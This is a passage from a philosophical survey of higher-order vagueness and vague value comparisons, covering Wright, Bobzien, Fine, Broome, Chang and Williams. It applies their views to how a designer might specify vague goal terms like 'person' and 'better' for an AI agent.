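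Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, derived a new sorites argument from the second principle. The derivation uses a rule called DEF, according to which anything that follows from premises that all begin with "definitely" is itself definite. Assuming that the second gap principle is definitely true, the argument runs as follows:

1. The single cell is definitely not definitely a person.
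2. Suppose that the human one millisecond later is definitely a person. By DEF, it is then definitely definitely a person.
3. That breaks the gap principle, so the human one millisecond later is not definitely a person.
4. This follows from premises that all begin with "definitely", so by DEF it is definite.
5. Repeating these steps for each millisecond shows that a three-year-old is not definitely a person.

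Wright warned that people may accept DEF because they confuse it with the undisputed principle that whatever follows from definite truths is definite. DEF is stronger. It allows the step from DA to DDA, so anyone who rejects S4 has to reject it. In the chain, DEF fails on translation 5, where it is definite that phase 6 is a person but not definite that this is definite. Giving up transitivity therefore stops Wright's original argument.

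Fara aimed a related argument at supervaluationists who define validity globally, since they accept the step from A to DA. Applied to the eleven phases, the argument starts with phase 0, which is not a person and therefore is definitely not a person. By the first gap principle, phase 1 is not definitely a person, and therefore it is definitely not definitely a person. By the second gap principle, phase 2 is not definitely definitely a person. After ten steps, we reach the negation of "phase 10 is a person" prefixed with ten Ds. But phase 10 is a person, so taking the step from A to DA ten times gives the same prefixed sentence without the negation. The gap principles therefore can't all hold in a finite series. In the chain, the second one fails on translation 10, where phase 9 is definitely not definitely a person and phase 10 is definitely definitely a person.

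A supervaluationist can block Fara's argument by defining validity locally, but *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* presents a paradox that this definition does not block. Call a claim *absolute* if it is definite at every order. There seem to be absolute truths. If a microscope shows no more hair on a man's scalp than on a billiard ball, it's hard to see how "he is bald" could fail to be definite at the hundredth order. Whatever is absolute is also absolutely absolute, because adding more "definitely"s to an endless series of them changes nothing. So "absolutely" obeys its own versions of S4 and DEF. If the gap principles are also absolute, Wright's argument works again with "absolutely" in place of "definitely".

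A defender of higher-order vagueness could deny that the gap principles are absolute (definite at every order), or that even the clearest cases are. Neither denial helps a designer who uses the instruction "Rely only on what is absolute", because the instruction either draws a sharp line, as in the chain, or excludes something that looked beyond doubt.

### Can the vagueness stop at some order?

Perhaps the designer doesn't need every order. If "person" is vague and "definitely a person" is vague, "definitely definitely a person" might still be precise, and the agent could use that. In *On the structure of higher-order vagueness*, Williamson (1999) presented an argument that this can't happen, without fully endorsing it. A sentence is first-order precise in a model if it has the same truth value at every point, or in our case on every translation. It is second-order precise if the same holds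 for every sentence we can build by putting D in front of the sentence or its negation and combining the results with "not", "and" and "or". Each higher order adds another round of Ds.

The argument depends on B, the principle that goes with symmetry. It shows that DA is equivalent to a sentence with three Ds:

- Applying B to DA gives "if DA, then definitely not definitely not-DA".
- Applying B to not-A and contraposing gives "if not definitely not-DA, then A". This holds on every translation, so we may put D in front of both halves, which gives "if definitely not definitely not-DA, then DA".

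So if DA is vague, a sentence with two more Ds is vague too, and by the same reasoning we can keep adding pairs of Ds without end. Every sentence is therefore precise, vague at the first order only, or vague at all orders. The chain illustrates the third possibility. "Phase 6 is a person" with six Ds is false on every translation, so that sentence is precise. But the three-D sentence in the argument is true on translations 1 to 5 and false on the rest, just like the sentence with one D. If adding "definitely" once doesn't make the goal precise, adding it repeatedly won't make everything about the goal precise either.

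Mahtani (2008), in *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*, replied that the relation needn't be symmetric, because "definitely" is itself vague. On some ways of making it precise, a claim has to hold over a wide range of interpretations to be definite, and on others a narrow range is enough. Suppose two people live five miles apart, and one counts anyone within ten miles as living nearby, while the other counts only people within one mile. The first would say that the two live near each other, and the second wouldn't. Similarly, one translation can be admissible from another without the converse holding. Mahtani addresses followers of Williamson's epistemic account, but notes that a supervaluationist who can treat "definitely" as vague may be able to reply similarly.

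This removes the argument's main support, but doesn't yet show that vagueness can stop at a higher order. Dorr's *How vagueness could cut out at any order* settles the formal question with a model whose points are the numbers between 1 and 2. From each point x, one can reach every point within x/3 of it. For every order n, the model contains a sentence that is vague at order n and precise at order n + 1. So a precise "definitely definitely" is at least coherent. The model doesn't show whether "person" behaves like this, and nobody has suggested how a designer could find the order at which its vagueness stops.

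Andrew Bacon, by contrast, rejects B so that the vagueness can continue past every finite order. Let A* stand for "A is definite at every order". If A*, then definitely A*, since another D adds nothing. B then implies that if not A*, then definitely not A*. So with B, what is definite at every order always has a sharp boundary, which it needn't have without B.

To see how, suppose translation 4 is no longer admissible from translation 3, although 3 is still admissible from 4. "Phase 6 is a person" is now definite at every order on translations 1 to 3, because no sequence of admissible steps leads from them to a translation that makes it false. On translation 4 it is not definite at every order, but this is not itself definite, because translation 3, on which the claim is definite at every order, is admissible from 4. The agent has more claims to rely on than before, but it is indeterminate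 whether this claim is one of them.

Rejecting B isn't enough to avoid the sharp boundary, though. Dorr discusses a weaker principle that Bacon points out, usually written B*: if it is definite that A implies DA, then not-A implies D(not-A). A* satisfies the condition, so B* alone brings the sharp boundary back. B* holds if every admissible step can be undone by a series of smaller steps to translations that are all admissible from where the original step began. Dorr shows that it holds in models where the width of the range changes gradually, as we'd expect if "definitely" is vague in the way Mahtani describes. To avoid the boundary, Bacon therefore needs a one-way step like the one we put between translations 4 and 3, and it isn't obvious what in people's use of "person" would produce one.

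### A vague theory of vagueness

Rosanna Keefe accepts that "admissible" is vague but denies that this is a defect in the theory. Supervaluationists state their theory in a *metalanguage*, a language for talking about another language, and "admissible" is a word in that metalanguage. Because it is vague, "true on every admissible precisification" also has borderline cases. Theorists describe those cases in a further metalanguage, whose terms are vague too, and no level has a precise boundary.

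This seems right as a defence of the theory. A definition can be correct and vague, as long as the vagueness on its two sides matches. If it is unclear whether a sentence is true, it should also be unclear whether it is true on every admissible translation. But the defence doesn't give an agent a list of admissible translations, and someone has to choose one before the agent can check a claim against every translation on it. On Keefe's view, many lists are acceptable, some clearly aren't, and there is no exact boundary between the two.

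### Borderline all the way up

Fara noticed that a finite series can have borderline cases of every order only if some of them are borderline at infinitely many orders. In *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness*, Bobzien (2015) proposes that all borderline cases are like this. On this *columnar* theory, every borderline case is borderline a borderline case, and every clear case is clearly a clear case, and so on at every higher order. There is only one borderline region, and no case is clearly in it.

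Bobzien reads "it is clear that A" as "one can tell that A", where "one" means anybody with no relevant handicap. The logic keeps T and S4 and rejects B. Under its distinctive axiom, if it is borderline whether A, then it is borderline whether it is borderline whether A. In the simplest version, the axiom holds in models where the admissibility relation is reflexive and transitive and every point leads to a *final* point, one from which only itself is admissible. The smallest interesting model has a starting point from which two final points are admissible. The stage 2 being is a person at one final point but not at the other. At the starting point, it is borderline whether the being is a person. It is also borderline whether this is borderline, since the question is settled at both final points and open at the start.

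This avoids the paradoxes, each of which, according to Bobzien, assumes either that there are clear borderline cases or that it is clear that there are borderline cases or borderline clear ones. Columnar logic refutes each of these assumptions. Bobzien thinks they seem obvious because people confuse two uses of "borderline". The word can mean that one can't decide whether a patch is blue or green, or that the patch belongs to a third category between the two. There are clear borderline cases in the second sense, but that sense has nothing to do with higher-order vagueness.

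In *Reply to Rosanna Keefe's 'Modelling higher-order vagueness'*, Bobzien quotes and answers Keefe's objections. One is that some cases are clearly borderline. Why can't someone determine that they can't determine whether a patch is red? Bobzien answers that anyone who could do this would have noticed something that distinguishes the patch from both the red and the non-red ones, and would have started using a third category. This is consistent, but it implies that a doctor who says "this is a borderline case, and I'm sure of it" is describing a third category instead of a borderline case between the original two.

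Keefe also complains that the theory fails to distinguish cases on the border of being clearly red from cases on the border of being clearly not red. Bobzien replies that people who separate them are using "borderline" to mean "only just", as when something is clearly red but only just. Keefe's more general complaint is that "borderline" has become a technical term, so the theory may not describe real borderline cases. Bobzien accepts that it is a technical term. The theory needs to explain why people hedge, disagree and change their minds in the middle of a series, and one can describe that behaviour without the word "borderline".

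Under the columnar theory, an agent can never tell that a case is borderline, so it can't clearly follow the instruction "ask your designer about borderline cases". But whenever it can tell that something is a person, it can also tell that it can tell. The designer should therefore make asking the default, so that the agent acts only when it reaches a clear verdict and doesn't have to classify a case as borderline before asking. This default doesn't determine which translations are admissible, and it assumes that an agent that seems to itself to have a clear verdict really has one.

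### Is higher-order vagueness an illusion?

Wright later concluded, in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, that there was nothing for these orders to describe. People postulate them because a row of patches seems to change from red to orange without an abrupt step. But Wright shows that precise words can also describe a smooth change without contradicting each other from one stage to the next. If Johnny grows from five feet to six, we can say that he is exactly five feet tall, then five feet give or take an inch, then exactly five feet one, and so on. Each description is compatible with its neighbours, and none uses the idea of a borderline case.

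Wright also has a different explanation of why "eminence" would be vague. To apply the word, people would need a concept of the things between hills and mountains, which they lack. Instead, they are unable to reach a settled opinion, which Wright calls a "drying of the springs of opinion". When someone judges that a case is borderline, the judgement may be about people, such as "people struggle to take a view here". If so, it makes no sense to ask for the boundary between persons and borderline persons, because "person" classifies beings, while "borderline person" describes how people react to them.

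In *Higher-Order Vagueness*, Bolton (2018) also rejects the traditional definition of a vague word as one with borderline cases and no knowable sharp boundaries, partly because that definition implies higher-order vagueness.

If Wright is right, no fact about "person" determines which translations are admissible. There are only facts about how firmly people apply the word, and an agent could study those. It might find that nearly everyone gives the same answer at phase 10, and that at phase 5 they disagree and change their minds from day to day. This is the most practical proposal so far, because it replaces the obscure question of which translations are admissible with one that evidence can answer. But it doesn't produce a list of them by itself, because somebody still has to decide how much hesitation makes a case unsettled, and on Wright's account no fact about persons makes that decision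 right or wrong.

### Vagueness without "definitely"

Kit Fine's later theory removes the operator that generates the orders of vagueness. In *Vagueness: A Global Approach* (2020), Fine treats vagueness as *global*, a feature of a range of cases and never of a single case. In his logic, one can consistently deny a conjunction of several sentences like "phase 5 is a person or it is not", each about a different phase, but not any one of them alone.

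Part of the motivation is an impossibility theorem. Fine wanted a description of the indeterminacy in a sorites series that was compatible with the obvious verdicts at both ends but incompatible with every sharp description. A sharp description is one that gives two neighbours in the series conflicting descriptions. He proved that, under very general conditions, no such description of the indeterminacy exists in a standard language with a "definitely" operator. The theorem is a problem for any attempt to express the absence of sharp boundaries by repeating that operator.

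In the new theory, the points of a model are *uses* of the language, some of which are compatible with each other. "Not A" is true at a use only if A isn't true at any use compatible with it. Williamson, reviewing the book in *Mind*, works through a model with two compatible uses, which we can adapt to the stage 2 being. It is a person at one use and a thing at the other. "It is not a person" is true at neither use, because each is compatible with the use at which it is a person. "It is a person or it is not" is therefore true only at the first use, and "it is a thing or it is not" is likewise true only at the second. The two are never true at the same use, so the denial of their conjunction is true at both uses. Williamson points out that this requires only one object, so "global" is a slightly misleading name.

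The new logic gives up a useful form of inference. From "Janet and John won't both be at the party" and "Janet will be there", we can no longer infer that John won't. In the two-use model, it is true throughout that nothing is both a person and a thing. At the first use the being is a person, yet it doesn't follow that it is not a thing. An agent that reasoned this way would lose much of the benefit of penumbral connections, which were the best argument for supervaluationism. Williamson, whose own theory keeps classical logic, also points out that a "definitely" operator is easy to define in Fine's models. Fine has to say that this definition doesn't express a genuine concept, and nothing in the models explains why.

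An agent that adopts Fine's later theory cannot ask which translations are definitely admissible. It can describe its goal as vague, but its designer cannot instruct it to act only on what is definitely so, and would need another way to tell it when to hold back.

### The quietest rave

Courts have to apply vague words even without a theory of vagueness. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, considers a British law that allows the police to shut down a night-time gathering whose amplified music is likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. Imagine a million organisers in court on the same day for refusing to turn off their music. The first distressed people across Shropshire, each of the others played imperceptibly more quietly than the one before, and the last listened to a Walkman. The court must convict or acquit each of them, so it has to draw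 a line somewhere, although no principle could justify convicting one organiser and acquitting the next.

Legal theorists have tried two remedies that correspond closely to proposals for agents. Ronald Dworkin suggested that a rule of interpretation could restrict a vague law to its indisputable core, which amounts to an instruction to rely only on what is definite. Endicott objects, as Joseph Raz had earlier, that there is no sharp line around the indisputable cases either. The other remedy, which Endicott constructs from Hans Kelsen's theory of law, treats the law as a frame containing all the admissible ways of making its words precise, and lets the court choose any of them. Someone with authority to select tall candidates certainly may not read "tall" as "over four feet", but nothing marks exactly where the permissible readings begin.

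The rest of the law can sometimes supply the missing precision. If a by-law requires cyclists to use lights "after dark", a magistrate might sensibly adopt the exact times when cars must use theirs. A designer could do something similar if a goal term had a precise and relevant counterpart elsewhere. But the broader principles judges use, such as protecting liberty or preventing harm, are themselves vague. The court could also look for an exact physical fact, such as which concert was the first at which a fixed proportion of residents produced a fixed amount of adrenalin. Endicott replies that such a difference between two nearly identical concerts would be a matter of luck, which doesn't justify treating one organiser as a criminal and the next as innocent.

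Endicott concludes that judges have a duty to resolve disputes that is independent of their duty to apply the law, so they must give an answer even when the law doesn't determine one. A designer who fixes a list of admissible translations is in much the same position. Choosing the list is a decision that requires authority, and an agent that drew up the list itself would be adding to its own goal.

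A court must either convict or acquit an organiser, but an agent can often stop and ask. This gives the designer a reason to include doubtful translations in the list. Any claim that is true on all ten translations in the chain is also true on translations 3 to 8, so a longer list can remove some of the agent's verdicts but can never reverse one. The agent will ask more often than it needs to. The designer still has to leave some translations out, because an agent with too long a list would have to ask whether a three-year-old is a person.

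## "Better than" as a vague relation: Broome and his critics, 1997 to 2022

Goal terms such as "person" sort things into those that count and those that don't. An agent that can't fully achieve its goal also has to rank outcomes, and "better" can be vague too. Suppose an agent must cause either a grade 4 injury at stage 2 or a grade 2 injury at stage 4, and it ranks an outcome that meets "no person is harmed" above one that doesn't. The first outcome is better on two of the nine precisifications, the second is better on two others, and they are equally good on the remaining five.

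This ranking is vague only because "person" and "harm" are. In *Vague Comparisons*, Constantinescu (2016) describes a kind of vagueness that would remain even if terms were exactly defined. Suppose Cee scores 97 on a test of numerical ability and 52 on a test of verbal ability, while Dee scores 75 on both. If we stipulate that anyone who scores at least 51 on each test is intelligent, both are. We still can't say who is more intelligent, because nothing determines how much one ability counts against the other. Similarly, a designer could give every goal term an exact boundary and still leave the agent unable to rank outcomes.

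### Sartre's student

A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Neither option seems better, and they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. But a slightly safer route to Britain would improve the second option without making it better than the first.

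John Broome calls two options *incommensurate* if neither is definitely better and they are not definitely equally good. He distinguishes two forms in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. In *hard* incommensurateness, it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. In *soft* incommensurateness, "better" is vague. Each precisification of "better" ranks the two options, but not all of them give the same ranking.

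In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson explains where the disagreement could come from. Katie is choosing between a cheap beach holiday in Florida and an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba. Each holiday gets a score of αP + A, where P measures how cheap it is, A measures how adventurous it is, and α is the rate at which price trades against adventure. Suppose that P and A are 20 and 10 for Florida and 10 and 15.5 for Churchill, and that it is vague whether α is 0.5 or 0.6. Churchill scores higher than Florida if α is 0.5 (20.5 to 20) and lower if α is 0.6 (21.5 to 22). A small rise in the fare that cuts Churchill's P to 9.9 changes neither ranking. So a vague exchange rate explains why small changes don't settle which holiday is better.

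On this view, "staying is at least as good as leaving, or leaving is at least as good as staying" is super-true if every precisification of "better" ranks every pair. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, admitted that logic alone doesn't guarantee this, since a precisification could be exact and still leave some pairs unranked. He dismissed the possibility because he had found no clear case of hard incommensurateness in any comparative, even an artificial one.

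### The collapsing principle

Broome's original argument against hard incommensurateness relied on his *collapsing principle*. According to this principle, if it is false that b is better than a, but not false that a is better than b, then it is true that a is better than b. Writing D for "definitely", if D(b is not better than a) and not-D(a is not better than b), then D(a is better than b). Broome meant the principle to hold for every comparative, including "redder" and "more impressive".

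He supported it with a story about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose an official has to choose between Exe and Wye, and finds it false that Wye was the greater Australian but not false that Exe was. The official needn't hesitate to name the suburb after Exe. Broome thought this could be obvious only if Exe really was greater.

To see how the principle works against hard incommensurateness, suppose that leaving with a 70% chance of reaching Britain is definitely neither better nor worse than staying, and definitely not equally good. Suppose also that the range of chances for which this is true has a vague upper edge, so that at 71% it is indeterminate whether leaving is better than staying or still incommensurate with it.

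1. Staying is definitely not better than leaving with a 70% chance, so it is definitely not better than leaving with a 71% chance.
2. It is not definite that leaving with a 71% chance fails to be better than staying.
3. By the collapsing principle, leaving with a 71% chance is definitely better than staying, which contradicts the supposition.

So a zone of hard incommensurateness can't have vague edges. Broome did not find exact edges credible, so he concluded that there is no such zone. But the principle also implies an exact edge on his own view, between the cases where leaving is definitely better and those where it is indeterminate whether leaving is better. He called that implication paradoxical and accepted it as the lesser evil.

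### China, France and Ireland

Carlson gave the first well-known counterexample in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, yet it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Broome replied that Carlson assumes the kind of indeterminacy that the principle excludes.

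In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson gives a case that is harder to dismiss. He prefers to take holidays in large countries, but size makes no difference to him among large countries or among countries that aren't large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. The three are otherwise equally good. "Large" therefore has two relevant precisifications.

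| Claim | France counts as large | France doesn't count as large | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland is better than France | false | false | super-false |
| France is better than Ireland | true | false | indeterminate |
| France is better than China | false | false | super-false |
| China is better than France | false | true | indeterminate |

The collapsing principle, applied to the first two rows, implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. France must then be better on every precisification, so it is definitely large. Applied to the last two rows, the principle implies that China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has to deny that France is a borderline case, and can then derive a contradiction.

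Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies that the contradiction follows, because a borderline large country may be better than one that isn't large and worse than one that is. France could then be definitely better than Ireland without being definitely large. Broome answers on Elson's behalf that France is either large or not large on every precisification, so none has such a middle rank. This seems right for a supervaluationist, but Gustafsson still rejects the principle because of a simpler case. Suppose baldness counts against a cavalier, and two cavaliers differ only in that one is definitely not bald and the other is borderline bald. The borderline bald cavalier is definitely not better than the other, but it is indeterminate whether the other is better than him.

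In the later chapter, Broome accepts Elson's counterexample and gives up the principle as a universal truth, though he thinks it may hold in common cases. He calls Elson's preference highly contrived and says he knows of no natural property with the same structure. But any goal that an outcome simply meets or fails has that structure. In the running example, the goal is definitely met if there is no injury and definitely not met if there is a grade 4 injury at stage 4. A grade 4 injury at stage 2 corresponds to France. An agent that applied the collapsing principle to these three outcomes would conclude that the stage 2 injury both definitely fails the goal and definitely meets it.

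The Canberra story also proves less than Broome thought. Elson has every reason to choose France over Ireland, since France is at least as good on both precisifications and better on one. The choice is therefore obvious even though France is not definitely better.

### Weaker principles and other grounds

Constantinescu defends the principle by restricting it to vagueness that would remain even if the underlying terms were exact, as in the comparison of Cee and Dee. This excludes the case of Alf and Beth, because a ruling on whether rhetorical skill matters would settle which of them is better. It would also exclude Elson's countries. The restriction isn't arbitrary, but it is hard to see why the Canberra official's reasoning should depend on the source of the vagueness.

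Another way is to weaken the conclusion. Carlson pointed out a weaker version that escapes counterexamples like Elson's, and *A more plausible collapsing principle* (Herlitz and Andersson 2018) defends it. On this version, if b is definitely not better than a, but a is not definitely not better than b, then a is definitely at least as good as b. France and Ireland satisfy this. The weaker principle still rules out hard incommensurateness with vague edges. On some precisification, leaving with a 71% chance is not better than staying, so the principle implies that the two are equally good. Leaving with a 70% chance is then worse than staying on that precisification, but it was supposed to be definitely not worse.

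Herlitz and Andersson consider the weaker principle at least as intuitive as the original. Broome agrees with Carlson that there is no reason to keep the weaker principle once the original has been refuted. Broome and Carlson seem to be right, because the weaker principle denies that a case can be borderline between "better" and "incommensurate", which is the point in dispute.

Elson defends the vagueness view without any such principle. Most evaluative comparisons involve several considerations, and the exchange rates between them are usually vague, so we should expect many pairs where nothing settles which item is better. Anyone who also believes in hard incommensurateness needs to give an example that vagueness can't explain. Elson admits that the view has the awkward result of counting Alf and Beth as incommensurate although one of them is clearly not worse.

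In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that every comparative "more F" in natural language obeys a principle that ethicists widely reject: of any two things to which the comparative applies, one is at least as F as the other. If they are right, every precisification of "better" ranks every pair of options, which fills the gap Broome left.

### A fourth relation

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang adds a fourth relation, *parity*, to "better", "worse" and "equally good". On this view, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, but neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. Parity is therefore a form of hard incommensurateness, though Chang stresses that items on a par can be compared.

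Chang's argument that such pairs are comparable uses a chain of small changes leading from a clearly comparable pair to the difficult one. No single change seems big enough to destroy comparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as a sorites argument relies on the vagueness of "heap".

Chang has a separate argument that these cases aren't just vague. Suppose Jack and Jill have to sort people as bald or not bald. When they reach Herbert, who is borderline, Jack can decide by flipping a coin, and if Jill sorts Herbert the other way, they have no real disagreement. But if they have to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative and give different answers, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments.

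Elson replies that if both players accept that neither artist was definitely more creative, they can't then argue for one of them on grounds of creativity. He also offers a fairer test, in which two officials have one college place left and two candidates. One candidate has test scores about 5% better, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. The officials might be told to admit the best candidate, or to admit the one with higher scores unless that candidate has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering. The first instruction calls for a value judgement, while the second is merely vague. In both cases the officials seem free to pick either candidate once they agree that the instruction doesn't settle the matter. This weakens Chang's argument considerably, because baldness and creativity differ in many ways besides the one Chang emphasises.

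### Room for both

In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009) defines "better" in a way that allows for both vagueness and parity. One option is better than another if every preference ordering a person may permissibly have ranks it higher. Two options are on a par if some permissible ordering ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. Vagueness arises when it is indeterminate which orderings are permissible.

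His example concerns adding a person to the world. A is the world as it stands. B adds a person at a level of well-being that makes the world neither better nor worse. C adds the same person at a somewhat higher level, where it is unclear whether the addition is still neutral or makes the world better. C is definitely better than B, which leaves five possible orderings of the three.

| Rank | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
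|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | C | C | A and C | A |
| Second | A | B | A and B | B | C |
| Third | B | A | | | B |

On one precisification, only P1, P2 and P3 are permissible, so C is better than A. On the other, all five are permissible, so C and A are on a par. B and A are on a par on both, because P1 and P2 rank them in opposite ways. So B is definitely on a par with A, but it is indeterminate whether C is.

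This violates both versions of the collapsing principle, but the model is consistent, so vague boundaries alone don't exclude hard incommensurateness. The model doesn't settle whether any two real options are definitely on a par, and Elson's demand for an example that vagueness can't explain still applies.

### Staying today and leaving tomorrow

Without the collapsing principle, Broome relies on two other considerations. One is that incommensurateness seems to come in degrees. As the route to Britain gets safer, leaving compares increasingly well with staying, even before it is definitely better. Suppose "better" has three precisifications. Leaving is better than staying if the chance of reaching Britain is above 30% on the first, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, and worse if the chance is lower. A 60% chance then makes leaving better on two precisifications, and a 40% chance on only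 one.

Broome turns this into a principle called *greatervaluation*. X is more F than Y if X is F on every precisification on which Y is F, and also on some precisification on which Y isn't. Here F is "better than staying", so leaving with a 60% chance has this property to a greater degree than leaving with a 40% chance. Unlike Iacona and Iaquinto's degrees of truth, this comparison needs no weights. Broome first proposed greatervaluation as a general truth but withdrew that claim after objections from Chang and Henrik Andersson. Some definitely red colours are redder than others, so differences in degree often have another source, which can override greatervaluation.

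In a zone of hard incommensurateness, leaving is definitely not better than staying, whatever the exact chance, so greatervaluation gives no gradation there. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, and Rabinowicz could supply a gradation of his own. When all five orderings are permissible, C is above A in three, and B is above A in only one of those three. C therefore does better against A than B does if Broome's test is applied to permissible orderings instead of precisifications.

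Broome's other consideration is a puzzle about sequences of choices. On the first day, the student can leave with a 60% chance of success, but he stays. By the next day that route has closed and the chance has fallen to 40%, but he leaves. Neither choice seems wrong, since neither option he rejected was definitely better. Yet he has ended up with a 40% chance when he could have had 60%. The table is based on the assumption that choosing an option is wrong when the only alternative is better.

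| Choice | Threshold 30% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: stays despite a 60% chance | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| Day 2: leaves with a 40% chance | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| At least one choice is wrong | true | true | true |

It is therefore super-true that the student did something wrong, although neither choice was definitely wrong. Broome thinks that this is the right verdict and that defenders of hard incommensurateness can't reach it, because on their view both choices are definitely permissible. He considers three replies for them:

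- Intentions tend to persist, and it is irrational to drop one without thinking. But the student may think again and change his mind.
- Chang holds that people can create new reasons by committing themselves. If the student had committed himself to his mother, staying might have become definitely better. But he may have chosen without any such commitment.
- On Rabinowicz's account, no permissible ordering ranks staying above the 60% chance and the 40% chance above staying, so the student can't have followed a single permissible ordering. But he may have changed his preferences overnight, and Broome sees nothing impermissible in that.

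Broome's solution has an advantage here, but it requires every precisification to rank staying against both ways of leaving. If some precisification left all these comparisons unsettled, neither choice would be wrong under it. Elson, who shares Broome's view of incommensurateness, doesn't think the view has a decisive advantage on this problem.

It also gives the student little guidance on the second day. He ought not to make both choices, and he can no longer undo the first, but Broome argues that it doesn't follow that he ought not to make the second. In Broome's counterexample, both ways of leaving are definitely better than staying, so a student who wrongly stayed on the first day should certainly take the poorer route on the second. An agent that reviewed its choices one at a time could thus find no definite mistake in any of them, even though the sequence as a whole definitely contains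 one.

### Instructions that use "better"

Suppose an agent faces the student's original choice, and neither option is definitely better. The table compares Broome's view with the view that the two options are definitely on a par.

| Claim | Broome | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Staying is better than leaving | indeterminate | false |
| Leaving is better than staying | indeterminate | false |
| One of them is at least as good as the other | super-true | false |
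| Neither is better, and they are not equally good | super-false | true |

This difference determines whether two similar-looking instructions are equivalent. A designer might write "choose an option that is at least as good as every alternative", or "never choose an option if a better one is available". On Broome's view the two are equivalent, because every precisification ranks the options. It is definite that at least one option satisfies both instructions, but indeterminate which. If the two options are on a par, both satisfy the second instruction, but neither satisfies the first, so an agent that took the first literally would have no permitted option.

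The views also differ on what happens when the agent asks its designer and the designer says that staying is better. On Broome's view, this answer makes "better" more precise without changing anything that was already definitely true. If the options were on a par, it was already definitely true that neither was better, so the designer has replaced the old ranking with a new one.

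## Choosing when it is indeterminate whether the goal is met

An agent can't always ask its designer about a borderline case, because the designer may be asleep or the decision may be due in ten seconds. The agent then has to act although nothing settles which option meets its goal. It can rely on claims that are super-true, but super-truth gives no rule for acting on the rest. The agent doesn't need such a rule if the same option is best on every precisification. The choice is difficult when the best option varies between precisifications.

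### Alpha and the Cabinet

In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen imagined a machine called the Cabinet. A person called Alpha goes in, and the machine disrupts her mind and body just enough that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Readers can adjust the disruption to suit their own theory of personal identity. If survival depends on memory, for example, the Cabinet erases some memories and leaves others.

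In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) adds a broker who offers Alpha a deal shortly before she goes in. If she pays 100 dollars now, Omega will receive thousands later. Alpha would otherwise spend the money on a last party. She is entirely selfish but cares about her whole future, so she would gladly pay if she were sure of being Omega.

Her life up to the Cabinet counts for −100, the years after it for +100, the riches for +100 and the party for +10. If Alpha is not Omega, the later years and the riches belong to somebody else and count for nothing.

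| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega | Average at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 | −40 |

The last column applies to a different machine that gives Alpha a real 50% chance of survival. With that machine she should invest, because an average of 0 is better than an average of −40. She can't take such an average with the Cabinet, because she already knows everything relevant about what it will do, and none of this gives her a probability that she is Omega. Investing is better by 90 on some precisifications and worse by 10 on the others, and she has no obvious way to weigh the 90 against the 10.

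To compare possible policies, Williams imagines repeating the offer with many duplicates of Alpha and with prizes of different sizes. Four patterns could emerge:

- Alpha always accepts, whatever the prize.
- She always rejects, whatever the prize.
- She accepts whenever the prize is above a certain threshold.
- She is inconstant, sometimes accepting and sometimes rejecting the very same offer.

Williams defends the fourth pattern, inconstancy, by eliminating the others, on the assumption that what matters to Alpha is whether Omega is the same person as her. If she always rejects, she treats Omega as somebody else, which makes indeterminate survival equivalent to non-survival, while always accepting makes it equivalent to survival. The threshold pattern makes sense if the boundary is merely unknown, or if truth comes in degrees, so someone who rejects both of those accounts of vagueness is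 left with inconstancy.

Williams admits that the elimination is only a sketch. It relies on inferring what Alpha thinks about her identity from how she behaves, but she might reject every offer out of caution without thinking that Omega is somebody else.

### If only definite truth counts

Another, more principled argument for rejecting every offer comes from *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (Williams 2014), which starts from the idea that belief aims at truth. If truth is super-truth, nobody should have any confidence in a claim that isn't super-true. "Alpha is Omega" isn't super-true, so Alpha's confidence in it should be 0.

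Let s be the value of Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, g the value of what Omega gets afterwards, and C Alpha's confidence that she is Omega. An option is then worth s + gC to her. If she invests, s is −100 and g is 200; if she rejects, s is −90 and g is 100. When C is 0, investing is worth −100 and rejecting is worth −90, so she should reject.

A bigger prize makes no difference, since Alpha multiplies it by zero. She also would not give up her party to save Omega from years of torture. The policy treats indeterminate survival the same as death, which is hard to accept because, on this theory, it is not true that she will die. The opposite policy, which requires truth on only one precisification, sets C at 1 and treats indeterminate survival like ordinary survival.

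Both policies remove the conflict between precisifications. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), illustrates this with a bower bird, which values an outcome by the number of blue things in it. The bird can add one clearly blue object or two borderline blue ones. If it counts blue things, it is indeterminate which option is better, because the second adds either two or none. If it instead counts things it is *true* to call blue, the answer depends on what truth requires. If truth is super-truth, the borderline objects add nothing and the first option is better. If truth on one precisification is enough, they add two and the second is better.

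Writing "it is true that" into a goal determines how the agent treats every borderline case. A designer may think the phrase changes nothing, because the two ways of counting are equivalent in classical logic.

### Caring by degrees

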